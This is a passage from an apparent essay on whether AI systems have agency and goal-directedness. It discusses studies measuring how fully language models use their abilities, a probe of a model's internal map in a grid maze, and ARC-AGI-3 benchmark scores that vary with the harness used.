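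The Transmitter's *NeuroAI and the hidden complexity of agency* defines agency as the ability to pursue goals autonomously over long periods, which even a simple worm has to some degree, and argues that joining modules for perception, planning and action will not produce it. An animal has to balance food, safety and mating, and neuroscientists do not know how it does so. This objection is stronger against agents that run unsupervised for weeks than against a model with one clearly stated task. The essay's example of a job that nobody could yet trust to an agent, submitting a grant proposal through a government website, could go out of date within months.

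### One pass, one answer, one agent

Some of the disagreement comes from using "language model" for systems of different extent.

In one pass, the network takes in the text so far and produces a probability for each possible next fragment. It cannot receive feedback from the environment about its output during that pass. The network may compare options internally, but the probabilities do not show that it does, because a high probability means that a fragment is likely to come next, not that it is the best way to reach a goal.

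*A whole answer* takes many passes, each of which receives everything written so far. The model can write down three possible moves, work out where each leads and reject two, so the evaluation loop can take place in the text even if no single pass contains it. It can also notice and correct an earlier mistake. But a written comparison is evidence of a real one only if it affects the choice, because a system can work out the right move and then play another, as Leela's network has done.

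An *agent* also acts and receives new observations, perhaps for hours. Its goal usually comes from a user's instructions, and a surrounding program, often called a *harness*, controls what actions it can take and how much of its history the model receives. Over a long run, the goal may depend as much on what the harness keeps in the model's input as on anything inside the network, so a failure after three hours may come from either the model or the harness.

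The rhyme experiments examine single forward passes and their effect on a line of text. They don't show whether an agent will stick to a task for hours, and an agent that does may be comparing its progress with the goal in the text it writes.

### Do models use the abilities they have?

If an agent fails at a task, it may lack the ability or it may not have applied it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate these. They define goal-directedness as the tendency to use available resources and capabilities toward a given goal, and measure it as

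GD = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of ability − random result)

All three results are averages. A score of 1 means that the model used all of its capabilities, even if it did the task badly, and 0 means that it did no better than chance.

In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The blocks were between 5 and 10 centimetres high. The model could measure any block as often as it liked, but each measurement was off by about 10%, so measuring several times gave a better estimate. To estimate the model's ability, the researchers gave it a separate test in which it only had to find the height of one block, and recorded its errors. They then simulated how tall a tower it would build if it measured every block that carefully. Two randomly chosen blocks make a tower of 15 centimetres on average. If the simulation gives 17 centimetres and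 the model's real towers average 16.5, its goal-directedness is (16.5 − 15) / (17 − 15) = 0.75.

The other tasks used up to five blocks as well:

- *Cognitive effort.* The model knows the heights and must divide the blocks into two towers that are as nearly equal as possible.
- *Plan and execute.* It must also build the towers, while 20% of its actions go wrong at random and irrelevant passages from Wikipedia sometimes interrupt it.
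- *Combined.* It must do all this without knowing the heights at the start.

The researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Most fell short of full goal-directedness (a score of 1). Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, scoring near 1 on some tasks. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once and wrote that it should probably measure again, but instead built a poor pair of towers.

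Goal-directedness was distinct from skill. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were almost perfect at building a specified set of towers, but did no better than the other models when they also had to plan the towers. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. Apart from the Gemini models, they also ranked in a similar order on a test of persistence, in which a tower of up to 15 blocks fell and the model could rebuild it or give up. Telling a model to "really go for it" raised its score, but not to the level its abilities allowed.

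A model can score low for reasons other than being less goal-directed. Everitt and colleagues note that training may have taught models to keep answers short and finish promptly, which would conflict with measuring a block ten times. Köhler's chimpanzee Koko, who pulled in the food and threw it away, would also have scored badly if judged by a goal he did not have.

A high score is weak evidence of how a system works internally. A thermostat that always switches correctly would score 1 because it makes full use of its limited abilities. The test measures performance after adjusting for differences in ability, so a weak model that uses its full ability can rank above a strong one that stops early. The tested models are also old now. Everitt and colleagues tried models that reason at length before answering but left them out of the results because these models often invented the environment's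 replies.

### A model in a maze

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines a model's internal representations as well as its behaviour. The researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B a text version of a grid with walls and asked it to reach a goal square, one step at a time. The model made the best move less often on larger grids and on grids with more walls. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no detectable difference, so the model had not merely learned to favour one direction.

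The researchers then tried something close to the experiments with rats. On some grids, the model needed a key to open a door, and it got the key every time. On others, they removed the door but left the key. The model still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and three-quarters of its suboptimal moves were toward the key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned from descriptions of games that keys lead to progress. This looks like a weak habit in behaviour that otherwise depends mostly on what the key is for. Unlike Adams and Dickinson's rats, though, the model could see that the door was gone, so a rule such as "get the key if there is a door" would also explain the 83% of runs in which it left the key alone.

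A separate small network, trained to read the model's activity, could reconstruct about 70% to 75% of the grid's squares before the model began to reason. It located the agent and the goal approximately and the walls poorly. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed one. The model may therefore have been moving sensibly toward the goal using an inaccurate map. But one or two of the four possible moves are usually right on any map, so some of the wrong moves must have been right on the reconstructed grid by chance.

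The model's activity also contained something like a plan. From this activity, the researchers could predict the model's next action 41.5% of the time before it reasoned and 66.5% of the time afterwards, compared with 25% for guessing. Before it reasoned, they could predict its first five actions exactly in 7.3% of cases, compared with about 0.1% for guessing.

The crucial test is to edit the map, as we did with the planner's, and see whether the route changes. Arghal and colleagues tried to move the agent or the goal by editing the model's activity. Changing a single layer where they had read the map had no effect. The model acted differently only when they changed all the layers at once, either in the part of the text that shows the grid or just before the answer. Changing every layer in the grid text comes close to giving the model a different grid. So they can read a map from the model's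 activity, but nobody has shown that the model uses that map to choose its route.

### When the agent has to discover the goal

The ARC Prize Foundation released the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark in March 2026. Unlike the tests discussed so far, it does not tell the agent what to achieve. The benchmark consists of small games on a grid of 64 × 64 coloured squares, and the player can press a few keys, click on a square or undo a move. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that the instructions tell a model only that it is playing a game and that its goal is to win. The model has to find out what counts as winning and what the keys do.

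Until an agent in this position has some idea of the goal, it cannot measure how far away it is, so feedback cannot start and step 4 of the evaluation loop is empty. The agent must try things, guess the goal and then plan toward it. Random play rarely succeeds because the designers accepted a level only if a random player would solve it at most once in 10,000 attempts, with some exceptions for the easy introductory levels.

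The score depends on how many actions a player uses compared with a good human player:

score for a level = (human actions / agent's actions)²

An agent that needs twice as many actions as the human gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. Scores are capped slightly above the human level. Later levels count for more, so in a game with five levels, an agent that finishes only the first, as efficiently as the human, gets 1/15, or about 7%. Reasoning and other internal work do not count as actions, so an agent can plan for as long as it likes without lowering its score.

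| Model | Date | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.20 | March 2026 | None | 0.10% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | None | 0.20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | March 2026 | None | 0.40% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | None | 0.50% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Standard | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |

The foundation published the September scores in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). It uses the same Standard harness for every company's models and treats the resulting 62.7% as the like-for-like figure. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed to manage what information the model retains during a long game. The March models ran without a harness, so the harness may account for part of the rise.

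Even in March, scores could depend heavily on the harness. On a version of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without a harness and 97.1% with one that researchers had built after seeing a few of the public games. On another game, it scored 0.0% either way. *DiG-bench* (2026), a paper on a related benchmark, cites a July 2026 OpenAI post. According to the post's title, enabling two settings tripled the company's ARC-AGI-3 scores.

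The foundation says that humans can solve 100% of the games. Ten people tried each game, and the designers considered it for the benchmark if at least two of the ten completed every level, so the 100% figure does not mean that a typical person solves every game.

It is also hard to be sure that a game is new to a model. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that Google's Gemini 3, while solving a puzzle from an earlier version of the benchmark, used the puzzle's standard numbering of colours, which its instructions had not mentioned. The foundation took this as a sign that such puzzles were common in the training data. It keeps most of the new games private for this reason, but a company could still train a model on many similar games. A high score would then depend partly on stored experience, which Chollet, who helped design the benchmark, would discount when measuring a system's intelligence.

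### What each kind of definition concludes

Under a response definition, all these systems have some intelligence, because they respond well to many new situations. The chess networks do so only within chess, and language models do so over a much wider range. The definition does not specify how much a lapse such as collecting a useless key should count against a system.

A performance definition can rank trained neural networks, but only once we specify what counts as the agent. GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% or 99.9% depending on its harness. The Provider Adapter is outside help if the agent is the model alone, but it is part of the agent, like an animal's memory, if the agent is everything that chooses the actions. Legg and Hutter's measure works with either choice, since it requires only a policy.

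The answers under the other two kinds of definition depend on how much of the system we include:

| System | Feedback definition | Evaluation definition |
|---|---|---|
| Ruoss and colleagues' chess program | Yes, over a game | Yes, one move ahead |
| Leela's network, one pass | No | Undecided: it predicts, but comparison is less well established |
| Sokoban agent | Yes, over a game | Probably |
| Language model, one pass | No | Undecided |
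| Language model, whole answer | Yes, if it corrects itself against the request | Yes, if the comparison it writes determines what it chooses |
| Language model as an agent | Yes, when it corrects for what its actions did | The same condition |

The classifications in the feedback column are fairly certain. A model that rebuilds a fallen tower because the user asked for a tall one meets the feedback definition. It has detected a deviation from a goal and acted to reduce it, even though the user set the goal.

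The evaluation column is easiest to fill in with confidence when engineers wrote the comparison into a program outside the network, as in the chess program or V-JEPA 2-AC. When training had to produce the comparison, researchers have mostly found only parts of it, such as predictions that affect the output and targets that exist before the action. They have rarely shown that a choice changes because one predicted outcome has become worse than another. Success on many goals does not show this either, because Richens and colleagues' theorem does not establish that an agent uses the model its choices encode.

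The missing step would be easiest to look for in written reasoning. A researcher could edit one line of a model's reasoning so that a move it had rated as good now leads to a dead end, then see whether the model chooses a different move. If it does, the written comparison was at least part of how it chose. If it makes the same move, something else determined the choice, and the written comparison may have had no more influence than the correct moves that Leela's network finds and then discards.
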